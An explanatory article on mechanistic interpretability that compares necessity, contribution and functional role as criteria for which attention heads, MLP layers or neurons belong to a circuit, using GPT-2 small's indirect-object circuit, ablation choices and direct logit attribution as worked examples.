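# Necessity, contribution and functional role: three criteria for what counts as a circuit component

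## What are the three criteria for counting a component in a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. A common form of explanation is the circuit, a small set of components, and the connections between them, that produce a behaviour the researcher has chosen, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. A component is any part that the researcher can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

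Researchers use three criteria to decide which components belong to a circuit. Under necessity, a component belongs if the behaviour fails without it. Under contribution, it belongs if it supplies part of the output. Under functional role, it belongs if it does an identifiable job in the computation. The three criteria often pick out different components, mostly because of how these networks work.

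### From text to scores

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

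In between, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position in the text. The vector starts out as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last of $L$ layers it is

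$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what the MLP layer adds.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, transforms the vectors there, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with high weights. The weights come from matching a query, computed at the current position, against a key computed at each position the head can attend to. An earlier component can therefore change where a head attends by altering its query. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. Much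 of the evidence on circuits comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads in 12 layers of 12. "Head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

An unembedding matrix converts the final stream into logits. This step is linear except for layer normalisation, which rescales the stream first. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, held the rescaling factor at its value from the actual run. Each component's output then adds a separate amount to every logit, and that amount is the component's direct effect.

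But later heads and MLP layers also read the component's output from the residual stream and respond to it nonlinearly. If a researcher replaces that output and lets everything later react, the resulting change in the logits is the total effect. This effect can be large even when the component has no direct effect. It can also be small when the direct effect is large, if later components compensate for the lost output.

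### What a circuit is

The idea of a circuit goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), in which Chris Olah and colleagues argued that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms that people can find by studying them. The nodes of their circuits were features, meaning interpretable directions in a network's internal space. Much of the later work on language models uses coarser pieces, namely whole heads and whole MLP layers. In both cases, researchers treat the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior".

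The three criteria specify what "responsible" means, which the definition leaves open. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two lines of circuit research. One looks for a minimal set of components that suffices to reproduce a behaviour across a dataset of prompts. The other traces how features lead to the model's decision on a single prompt. Deciding which components belong in the circuit matters especially for the first line, because finding a minimal set requires a way to tell which components can be left out.

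*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies an account of mechanistic explanation from the philosophy of science to language models. In this account, an explanation identifies the parts, their causal interactions and the organisation through which they give rise to the phenomenon. By this standard, a description of a circuit that lists the right heads but not what each one does is incomplete, however well the circuit reproduces the behaviour.

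### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues worked out their circuit on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name in the sentence. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from templates, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

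A simple recipe solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the 144 heads carry out something like this recipe. They found the heads by working backwards. They first looked for heads that act on the logits directly, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on towards the input. At each step they swapped in a head's value from a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference moved. They then studied where each head attends and what it writes, and sorted the 26 into seven groups:

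- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token that follows it.
- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and signal that this name has occurred before.
- Induction heads produce the same kind of signal by another route: at the second "John" they attend to the token after the first one, where the previous-token heads left their information.
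- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the right answer.
- Backup name mover heads do not normally move the name to the output, and take over that job when an experimenter ablates the name movers.

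Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value meant to carry no information about the task.

Deciding which components belong in this circuit is already difficult. The negative name movers work against the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain, and the backup name movers contribute little to it when the model runs normally. Wang and colleagues included both groups but did not investigate the MLP layers in detail. In early tests, the model still did the task well when they ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first.

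Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) re-measured the 26 heads of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts in their preprint *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They describe the circuit as the nearest thing the field has to a known right answer in a realistic language model, because Wang and colleagues characterised it by hand, down to token positions and functional roles, and ablated heads in groups as well as one at a time. This makes the circuit useful for comparing criteria, but a weaker guide to how often they disagree elsewhere. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the logits, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

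### Necessity, contribution, functional role

Barez and colleagues define necessity as all-or-nothing: a component is necessary if the behaviour disappears when it is removed. In practice, an ablation gives a number, such as a drop in logit difference, and "necessary" means that the drop is large. This number measures the effect of removing the component while everything else stays in place. In GPT-2 small, for example, nearly every MLP layer is dispensable on its own, but the model fails when all of them are removed. Papers often pair necessity with sufficiency, which means that the behaviour occurs when only the component in question is active. Sufficiency fits whole circuits better than single heads.

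Contribution is how much of the output we attribute to a component. There are several ways to measure it, so a figure means little unless the measure is stated. The simplest measure is the direct effect, which has the advantage of being additive because the final residual stream is a sum. The direct effects of all components on the logit difference, plus the embedding's share and any constant terms, add up to the logit difference.

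A component's direct effect leaves out everything it does through other components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a preprint that ranks components by what they write straight to the output, acknowledges that its ranking misses any component that acts only by changing what a later one computes, however much the prediction depends on it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), another preprint, captures some of these indirect effects by tracing contributions from one component to the next inside GPT-2 small. But tracing a contribution doesn't show whether it is causally necessary, which depends on what would happen if it were missing.

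A component's functional role is a description of the job it does, whereas necessity and contribution are measured as numbers. The description has to be specific enough to predict the component's behaviour on new inputs. "Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to" qualifies because it predicts what the head will do on sentences with other names, and it could turn out to be false. "Head 9.9 matters for IOI" is not specific enough, even if it is true.

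An ablation score cannot describe a component's functional role. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), a preprint on attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, treats ablation as a way to find heads worth studying, but not to explain why they matter. Researchers can also agree on a measurement and still label the head differently. In the patching experiment in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), run on 30 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the top three heads were 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, the same three that Wang and colleagues call name movers. Head 10.7 scored negative in both studies, but the newer preprint describes it as a backup head, while Wang and colleagues call it a negative name mover. A backup head would help with the task once the name movers were gone, whereas a negative name mover pushes the right name down while they are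 working. The negative score alone fits the second description better, but only further experiments on the head could settle what it does with and without the name movers.

Papers often use "importance" for both necessity and contribution, as McGrath and colleagues did deliberately. They measured the importance of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by direct effect and by ablation, using prompts that call for a fact. They expected the ablation figure to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer removes its own output and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures disagreed in most layers, and the direct effect was usually larger.

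In other papers the shift is easier to miss. *HydraHead* (2026) introduces activation patching (replacing a component's value with its value on a different prompt) to measure a component's contribution, then a few sentences later uses the same number to measure its "causal necessity". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use "causal importance" for the effect of an ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use importance and causal contribution when discussing patching, then show that two standard patching methods rank the same heads differently. So a reader has to check the experiment to know what a paper means by an "important head".

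### Four parts and three verdicts

The disagreement is easy to see in an invented network with four parts. The network outputs a single score, which one can think of as a logit difference.

S (for "source", not the S in S-inhibition) passes information to A and B but writes nothing directly to the output. A uses the information to add 2 to the output. B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 1.5 if A is missing. R does nothing on 98 out of 100 inputs and subtracts 1 on the other two. The usual output is therefore 2, all of it from A.

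Removing A lowers the output to 1.5, a loss of only 0.5, because B becomes active. Removing B alone changes nothing, but removing both A and B lowers the output to 0, a loss of 2. Removing S also lowers the output by 2, because A and B both depend on S. Removing R raises the output by 1 on two inputs in 100, an average gain of 0.02.

| Part | Mean contribution (direct effect) | Loss when removed alone | Functional role |
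|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 (joint second) | 2 (first) | supplies A and B with information |
| A | 2 (first) | 0.5 (second) | writes the answer |
| B | 0 (joint second) | 0 (third) | writes the answer if A is missing |
| R | −0.02 (last) | −0.02 (last) | lowers the score on a rare kind of input |

The last column has no ranking, because a part either has a role or doesn't. If a researcher keeps every part that scores above 0.1, the circuit is A alone by contribution, and S and A by necessity. All four parts count if the test is whether a part has a job one can state. The three criteria therefore give three different circuits for the same network, even though its workings are not in doubt.

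The contributions sum to 1.98, which is exactly the average output once R's rare subtractions are included. The losses sum to 2.48, which is more than the average output. Removing A and B separately gives losses that add up to 0.5, but removing them together lowers the output by 2. A loss of 0.5 for A therefore measures how much worse the network does without A when B is still there, not whether A is responsible for a quarter of the output.

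Contribution and necessity scores alone cannot distinguish B from an irrelevant component. A fifth part with no connection to the rest of the network would score 0 on both, just as B does. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that there are models in which a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same effect when ablated singly, and the same gradient (the rate at which the output responds to small changes in the component). No score built from those measurements can distinguish the two. Removing A first does distinguish them, because the loss from removing B then rises from 0 to 1.5, while the loss from removing the unconnected part stays at 0.

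R halves the output on the two inputs where it acts, but averaging over 100 inputs shrinks that effect to almost nothing. A researcher who tested only inputs of this rare kind would rank R among the components with the largest effects. R lowers the score, but it may not be a defect. If A's answer is wrong on those inputs, a good network should lower the score there. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the negative name movers might help the model hedge against costly mistakes.

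The parts have rough counterparts in the IOI circuit. A resembles the name movers and B the backups. S is like the duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads, which affect the output through the name movers. R has no close match. The negative name movers do push down the right answer, but by a large amount and on ordinary IOI prompts. The invented network is also a much too easy case because its four roles are stipulated, whereas for a real head somebody has to discover the role and then show that the description is right.

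Which of S, A, B and R belong to the circuit, and in what sense?

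## How does one show that a component is necessary?

The basic test of necessity is to ablate the component and see how much worse the model does. The researcher has to choose a behaviour, a set of prompts, a metric, a replacement value and something to compare the result with, and each choice can change the answer.

### An ablation experiment from start to finish

In their preprint *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, make a verb agree with its subject. The task was to choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They used 400 such pairs of prompts to find candidate components and a separate 192 pairs to test them, so that a component could not pass just because of quirks in the prompts used to find it.

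Their metric was the agreement gap $G$, the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, averaged over prompts. For the replacement value they took the component's average activation over the first set of prompts. Singular and plural subjects were equally common there, so the average should say little about which one the prompt contains. Finally, they compared the ablated model with the intact one:

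$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{intact}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{intact}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the ablation eliminated the model's preference for the right verb, and 0 means that it left the preference unchanged. The score exceeds 1 if the preference shifts to the wrong verb, and it is negative if the ablation strengthens the preference for the right one.

The formula doesn't set a threshold, so Yao and colleagues chose 50%. They took the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that reached it on both this measure and a measure of sufficiency. The resulting circuit had about 42 neurons at the subject's position after 8,000 training steps and 21 after 18,000. A higher threshold would usually give a larger circuit.

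Comparing only with the intact model has a weakness, because removing any sizeable piece of a network does some damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, another preprint, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore also ablated a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP layers as the circuit. Their score is the accuracy after ablating the random set minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. It averaged 0.56 over six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, but only 0.11 when they picked the circuits with a different attribution method (a way of estimating each component's effect from gradients). A low score can therefore mean that the method picked the wrong components, and doesn't show that the task has no necessary ones.

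### What to put in the component's place

An ablation has to replace a component's output with some value, because later components always read something from the residual stream. The usual choices of value test different things.

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | What if the component wrote nothing? |
| Mean | its average over a set of prompts | What if it wrote the same typical value every time? |
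| Resample | its value on another prompt, drawn at random | What if it responded to the wrong prompt? |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do without what the component knows about the prompt? |

Suppose a head writes 11 on half of the prompts and 9 on the rest, and only the difference between them matters for the task. Zero ablation removes that difference, but it also removes the average of 10, which later components may rely on. Mean ablation always writes 10, so it removes only the difference. Resampling writes the right value half of the time and the wrong one the other half, so later components sometimes receive false information rather than none. Optimal ablation writes the constant that harms the output least, which may not be 10.

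Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They argue that ablations do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model was using. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one, or receives a combination of signals that it never met in training. Only deletion bears on whether the component's information is needed. To keep spoofing low, they replace the component's output with

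$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

No replacement chosen without looking at the prompt can do less damage on average than optimal ablation. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. The interesting result is how much smaller the losses under optimal ablation were. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. If Li and Janson are right about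 the two kinds of damage, most of what the older methods measured for a typical component was spoofing.

Optimal ablation still isn't the right choice for every purpose. It gives a score of zero to a component that writes the same vector on every prompt, even if the model's performance would collapse without that vector. Zero ablation counts such a component, so it is the better choice for a researcher who wants to know what it takes to produce the behaviour from scratch.

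Researchers also often take the replacement from a matching prompt, as Wang and colleagues did with their sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves whatever the two prompts share, so the experiment tests only what differs between them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) concludes that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

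The result also depends on the choice of matching prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues took replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, replacing induction head 5.5 caused the second-largest loss among GPT-2 small's 144 heads. When they instead swapped the two names in the sentence, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26. The swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so a head that responds to repetition behaves similarly on both sentences, and exchanging its values changes little.

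Changing the ablation method affects some results much more than others. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and got an average necessity of 0.59 instead of 0.56, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 or more across models and tasks. They didn't try resampling. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the damage from ablating each one alone, and checked how well the ranking picked out the IOI circuit's backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691 and mean ablation 0.753.

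A finding can disappear when the ablation method changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a preprint, reports that circuits did slightly better on the kind of input they were extracted from. The effect was statistically significant in every model under resampling, but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two of the models it reversed. The preprint attributes the original effect to the resampled values rather than to any real specialisation of the circuits.

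Researchers also choose methods for practical reasons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but acknowledges that it can push the model into states it never normally enters and can remove variation the model needs. The stricter alternative, causal scrubbing, swaps in values from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Even part of that test was much harder for the paper's circuits to pass. That difficulty explains the choice of mean ablation, but it isn't evidence that mean ablation gives the right answer.

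### Prompts, metric and the rest of the model

Necessity is relative to the replacement value, then, and also to the prompts, the metric and whatever else is left running.

Li and Subramani show how much the prompts matter in an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, where the components were learned features of the residual stream. Ablating the 256 features shared by the IOI prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own highest-ranked features, however, cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The second ablation also removed several times as many features, so the comparison is uneven. Still, it shows how a search for components that matter on most prompts can miss those that are important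 for individual prompts.

How much damage an ablation appears to do depends on the metric. If a model favors the correct name by 3.5 logits and an ablation cuts that lead by 3, the model loses most of its preference but its accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy also can't show much damage when the model barely succeeded before the ablation. Gemma 2 2B got 51% of the test items right on a true-or-false logic task, so its near-zero necessity score is almost no evidence about the circuit.

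The measured effect of removing a component depends on what is left running, because later components can compensate. In *Slaying the Hydra*, a second 2026 preprint on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs as a group, and the logit difference fell by only 0.14. When they also held some of the later heads at their normal values, so that those heads couldn't react, it fell by an average of 1.16. The first figure measures the effect of losing the name movers after later heads have compensated, and the second is closer to the name movers' own contribution.

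### Necessary and sufficient

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, as when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone. If the behaviour needs both components, each is necessary but not sufficient.

To test whether a whole circuit is sufficient, researchers usually keep the circuit and ablate everything else. The resulting score, called faithfulness, is high when the circuit alone behaves like the full model. It can be hard to define "everything else", especially for a single component, so Yao and colleagues used a different test. They took the component's value from the prompt with "keys", put it into the run on the prompt with "key", and measured how far the model moved towards "are". Their necessity test removes information about grammatical number, whereas this test replaces it with the wrong number.

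Sufficiency scores tend to be more sensitive to the replacement value than necessity scores, because keeping only the circuit means replacing nearly the whole model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the necessity score of the same components ranged from 74% to 81% across zero, mean and resample ablation. The circuit alone preserved 33% of predictions under zero ablation but only 3% under resample ablation.

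A method built to find necessary components can do worse on sufficiency, and vice versa. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared their own method, which learns to choose a circuit by ablating it, with Matryoshka Attribution, which learns by ablating everything outside the circuit. Across 15 combinations of model and task, their method did better on necessity in 12, while Matryoshka Attribution did better on sufficiency in eight. The developers of one method ran this comparison, but one would expect this pattern from how the two methods learn.

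### Ablating components together

Most claims about circuits concern sets of components, and as the invented network showed, the damage from removing a set need not be the sum of the damage from removing its members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an exact relation between the two. For two components it is

$$L(A,B) = L(A) + L(B) + X(A,B)$$

where $L$ is the loss from ablating what is in the brackets and $X$ is the interaction between the two. For A and B in that network, which cost 0.5 in all when removed separately and 2 when removed together, $X$ is 1.5. It is positive because each can cover for the other. S and A, on the other hand, form a chain. With S gone, removing A costs nothing more, instead of the usual 0.5, so $X$ is −0.5. The real circuit has such chains as well. For all 36 pairs made up of one S-inhibition head and one of the heads that supply it with information, the interaction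 was negative, between −0.004 and −0.503.

A larger set has one interaction term for every group of two or more of its members. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million such terms, so it is impractical to work out the effect of the whole circuit from its parts. Researchers have to ablate the whole set and measure the result.

The size of the loss then needs a scale. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score that they call "kill", which is the damage from patching the circuit with values from a contrasting prompt, divided by the damage from patching every candidate component:

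$$\text{Kill} = \frac{Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{circuit patched}}}{Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{all patched}}}$$

$Y$ is the average score on the task, such as the logit difference. A kill of 1 means that removing the circuit harms performance on the task as much as removing all the candidates. Kill does not measure harm to other tasks, which the preprint measures separately.

A kill can be greater than 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched GPT-2 small's heads on their 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, again taking the replacement values from the three-name sentences. Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Patching only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75, which would be a kill of about 1.29. Patching only the circuit had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result.

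The other 118 heads account for the discrepancy. Patching them with the circuit intact lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they were helping. Patching them when the circuit was already patched raised it by 1.08, so they had been lowering it. The interaction between the two groups is the gap between these effects, −2.52. Adding it to the groups' separate effects gives the combined effect, apart from rounding: 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68.

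With all 144 heads patched, nothing can carry information about Mary or John to the end of the sentence, so the model should be roughly indifferent between the two names. With only the circuit patched, the other heads still carry information from the real sentence and push the model towards "John", so its average logit difference falls to about −1. The larger figure therefore reflects a model that favours the wrong answer. That is a worse result than having no preference, but it doesn't mean that more of the ability has been removed.

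How much the 118 heads matter depends on whether the circuit is present. They contribute +1.44 with it and −1.08 without it.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already found something similar when they removed connections instead of heads. Knocking out the whole model hurt IOI performance less than knocking out the circuit. They also devised a stricter test of necessity, under which no information about the task may survive the circuit's removal. If none survives, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores across prompts. Two circuits written into models by hand passed, as did a circuit for repeating earlier text. The IOI circuit failed because some of the information needed for the task remained after its removal, even though removing it greatly reduced performance on average.

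### Twenty connections for animacy

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, a preprint by Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), contains one of the better-controlled necessity tests. They studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" can also be followed by a thing. Their metric was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. They tested GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the prompt pairs it handled correctly, about half of the total.

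They first ranked the connections between components (edges) by estimated importance, then ablated the top 20 by giving each edge its value from the contrasting prompt. A score of 1 means the model behaves as it normally does on the original prompt, and 0 means it behaves as if it had read the contrasting one. The ablation brought all four models below 0.1, from 0.014 in GPT-2 small to 0.056 in Gemma 3 4B.

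Random sets of the same size had no comparable effect, but that is a weak control because most edges in a large model are irrelevant to any one task. For a stronger control, Punzo and colleagues ablated other highly ranked edges, in successive sets of 20 from rank 21 to rank 200 and in 100 random sets of 20 from the same range. The most damaging of these sets left a score of 0.583, in Qwen 3 4B. The measured damage also depended heavily on the metric. The worst of Qwen's 100 random sets cut the score by a quarter, to 0.749, while accuracy stayed at 96.5% or higher.

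Sufficiency required far more edges than necessity did. Restoring a score of 0.85 meant keeping 1,342 edges in GPT-2 small and 16,806 in Llama 3.2 3B. A behaviour can therefore depend on a very small set of edges that is far from sufficient to produce it alone.

Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit. They deleted the full circuit from the graph and searched the rest again, and no circuit they found scored above 0.0005. When they deleted only the top 20 edges, the best score was 0.056. They caution that this doesn't rule out distributed redundancy. A backup might be spread over many more edges, or show up only with a different objective or different prompts.

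The second search adds less than it seems to. Its best scores, from 0.016 to 0.056, are close to the models' scores when the top 20 edges were ablated and everything else was left running. Any backup that could take over by itself would have raised those earlier scores.

The replacement value is a more serious limitation. An edge that carries its value from the contrasting prompt supplies information about the wrong verb, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. A backup would have to override that signal as well as supply the missing information. The experiment gives good evidence that these 20 edges control the choice between animate and inanimate nouns on these prompts. It doesn't show whether the models could still make that choice if the edges carried no information, which mean or optimal ablation of the same edges could test.

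## How does one measure what a component contributes?

Researchers can estimate how much of the output a component supplies in several ways. Two standard methods give results that differ by a factor of nearly nine for one attention head in GPT-2 small.

### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest method, direct logit attribution, needs only one run of the intact model. At the position where the model predicts the next token, the final residual stream is the sum $\sum_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is what component $i$ wrote there and the embedding counts as a component. Layer normalisation subtracts the stream's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a fixed scale and shift. Researchers can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The logit of token $t$ is then

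$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i c_i \cdot w_t + b_t$$

where $w_t$ is the unembedding vector for that token and $b_t$ is a constant. The standard deviation depends on the whole stream, so strictly speaking no term belongs to one component alone. Direct logit attribution ignores this and treats $\sigma$ as a constant, fixed at its value from the actual run. On the IOI task, component $i$'s share of the logit difference is

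$$\frac{c_i \cdot (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

The shares add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant. A positive share means that the component pushes the model towards "Mary".

As McGrath and colleagues point out, only what a component writes at the final position can have a direct effect on the prediction. Anything written earlier in the sentence can affect it only through a later attention head. What the duplicate-token heads write at the second "John" therefore has zero direct effect, however much the later heads depend on it.

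### What freezing the normalisation hides

A small example shows what we miss when we freeze $\sigma$. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, normalisation divides it by its length, and the score is the first coordinate of the result. Three components, D, E and F, write (3, 4), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The stream is their sum, (6, 8), so its length is 10 and the score is 0.6.

| Component | Writes | Share with the length frozen | Exact loss when we subtract it from the stream |
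|---|---|---|---|
| D | (3, 4) | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| E | (3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| F | (0, 4) | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Sum | (6, 8) | 0.60 | 0.02 |

D points in the same direction as the whole stream. Subtracting it halves both the stream's length and its first coordinate, so the score stays at 0.6. F adds nothing to the first coordinate, but it lowers the score by making the stream longer. Freezing the length hides both facts, but it gives shares that add up to the score, which the exact losses don't.

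A real network has far more components, so each changes the length less, but the error can still be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the frozen share with the exact direct effect for every head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the exact effect. They also fine-tuned a version of the model that divides by a constant instead of $\sigma$, and in that version the two measures agree exactly.

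GPT-2 medium has real counterparts of F. Its last MLP layer contains "confidence neurons", which write large vectors that move all the logits by about the same amount. When Baroni and colleagues ablated three of them, the model's predictions got worse. The same ablations made no difference in the version without normalisation, so these neurons apparently work by changing $\sigma$. Direct logit attribution on a logit difference would give them a share close to zero, because equal changes to the two names' logits cancel out.

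Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive how much the rescaling matters when one ablates a head with no later components to react:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\sigma'$ is the standard deviation after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own share. If the logit is 15, the head's share is 0.5, and the ablation removes the whole share and shrinks the standard deviation so that $\sigma$ is 2% larger than $\sigma'$, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda checked whether the standard deviation shrinks when one last-layer head in Pythia-160M is ablated, using the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. It shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation,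 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

The first term is proportional to the score. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task is 3.56, so the same 2% would be only 0.07. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so their 49% may overstate the error in studies that use logit differences.

### Why early layers are harder to read

Direct logit attribution also assumes that what a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Earlier components have more components after them that could remove their output.

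Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that later heads in a four-layer model remove most of what an earlier head writes. Head 0.2 writes a vector in the first layer, and the next layer barely changes it. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 then write in the opposite direction and together cancel about 91% of it. When Janiak and colleagues hid head 0.2's output from those six heads, 91% of the vector remained after layer 2's attention heads, compared with 12% normally. So the six heads were responding to head 0.2's output, not writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

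The shares still add up correctly, because the six heads have negative shares that offset much of head 0.2's positive one. But it would be a mistake to read head 0.2's share as help with the prediction. Janiak and colleagues built four prompts to show this. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". By direct logit attribution, head 0.2 raises the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But when they fed the head unrelated text instead, 300 times, its share hardly changed. The shares of the other top-scoring heads changed a great deal.

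Direct logit attribution implicitly compares each component with one that writes nothing. This matters for head 0.2, which writes much the same thing whatever the text. Compared with its own average output, head 0.2 would have a share near zero on these prompts. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing on prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push towards one word averages out. The IOI sentences already do this, since the same name is the right answer in some and the wrong one in others. The head 0.2 example covers one head in a small model, on prompts chosen to mislead, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

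### Direct effect and total effect

Ablation gives a different measure of contribution, the total effect, because later components are free to react to the change.

In the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Their outputs matter because later layers use them. For the last layers, nearly all of the total effect is direct, since few layers come after them. A ranking by direct effect therefore favours components near the end of the network.

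The total effect includes the effects a component has through other components, but it also includes how other components respond to the change, as when B compensates for A in the invented network. A single-component necessity test measures the same quantity, so a paper that uses the total effect to measure contribution has merged the two criteria.

### Four runs instead of two

An ablation compares two runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use four, which lets them measure how far a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. They take a normal prompt $a$ and a contrasting prompt $a'$, and combine the component $M$ and the rest of the model in every way:

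| Run | Prompt the model reads | Component's value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $Y(a)$ | normal | normal |
| $Y(a, M(a'))$ | normal | contrasting |
| $Y(a', M(a))$ | contrasting | normal |
| $Y(a')$ | contrasting | contrasting |

The noising effect (NIE) is what the model loses when the component alone gets the contrasting value. The denoising effect (PIE) is what it regains when the component alone gets the normal value back:

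$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The difference between them is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

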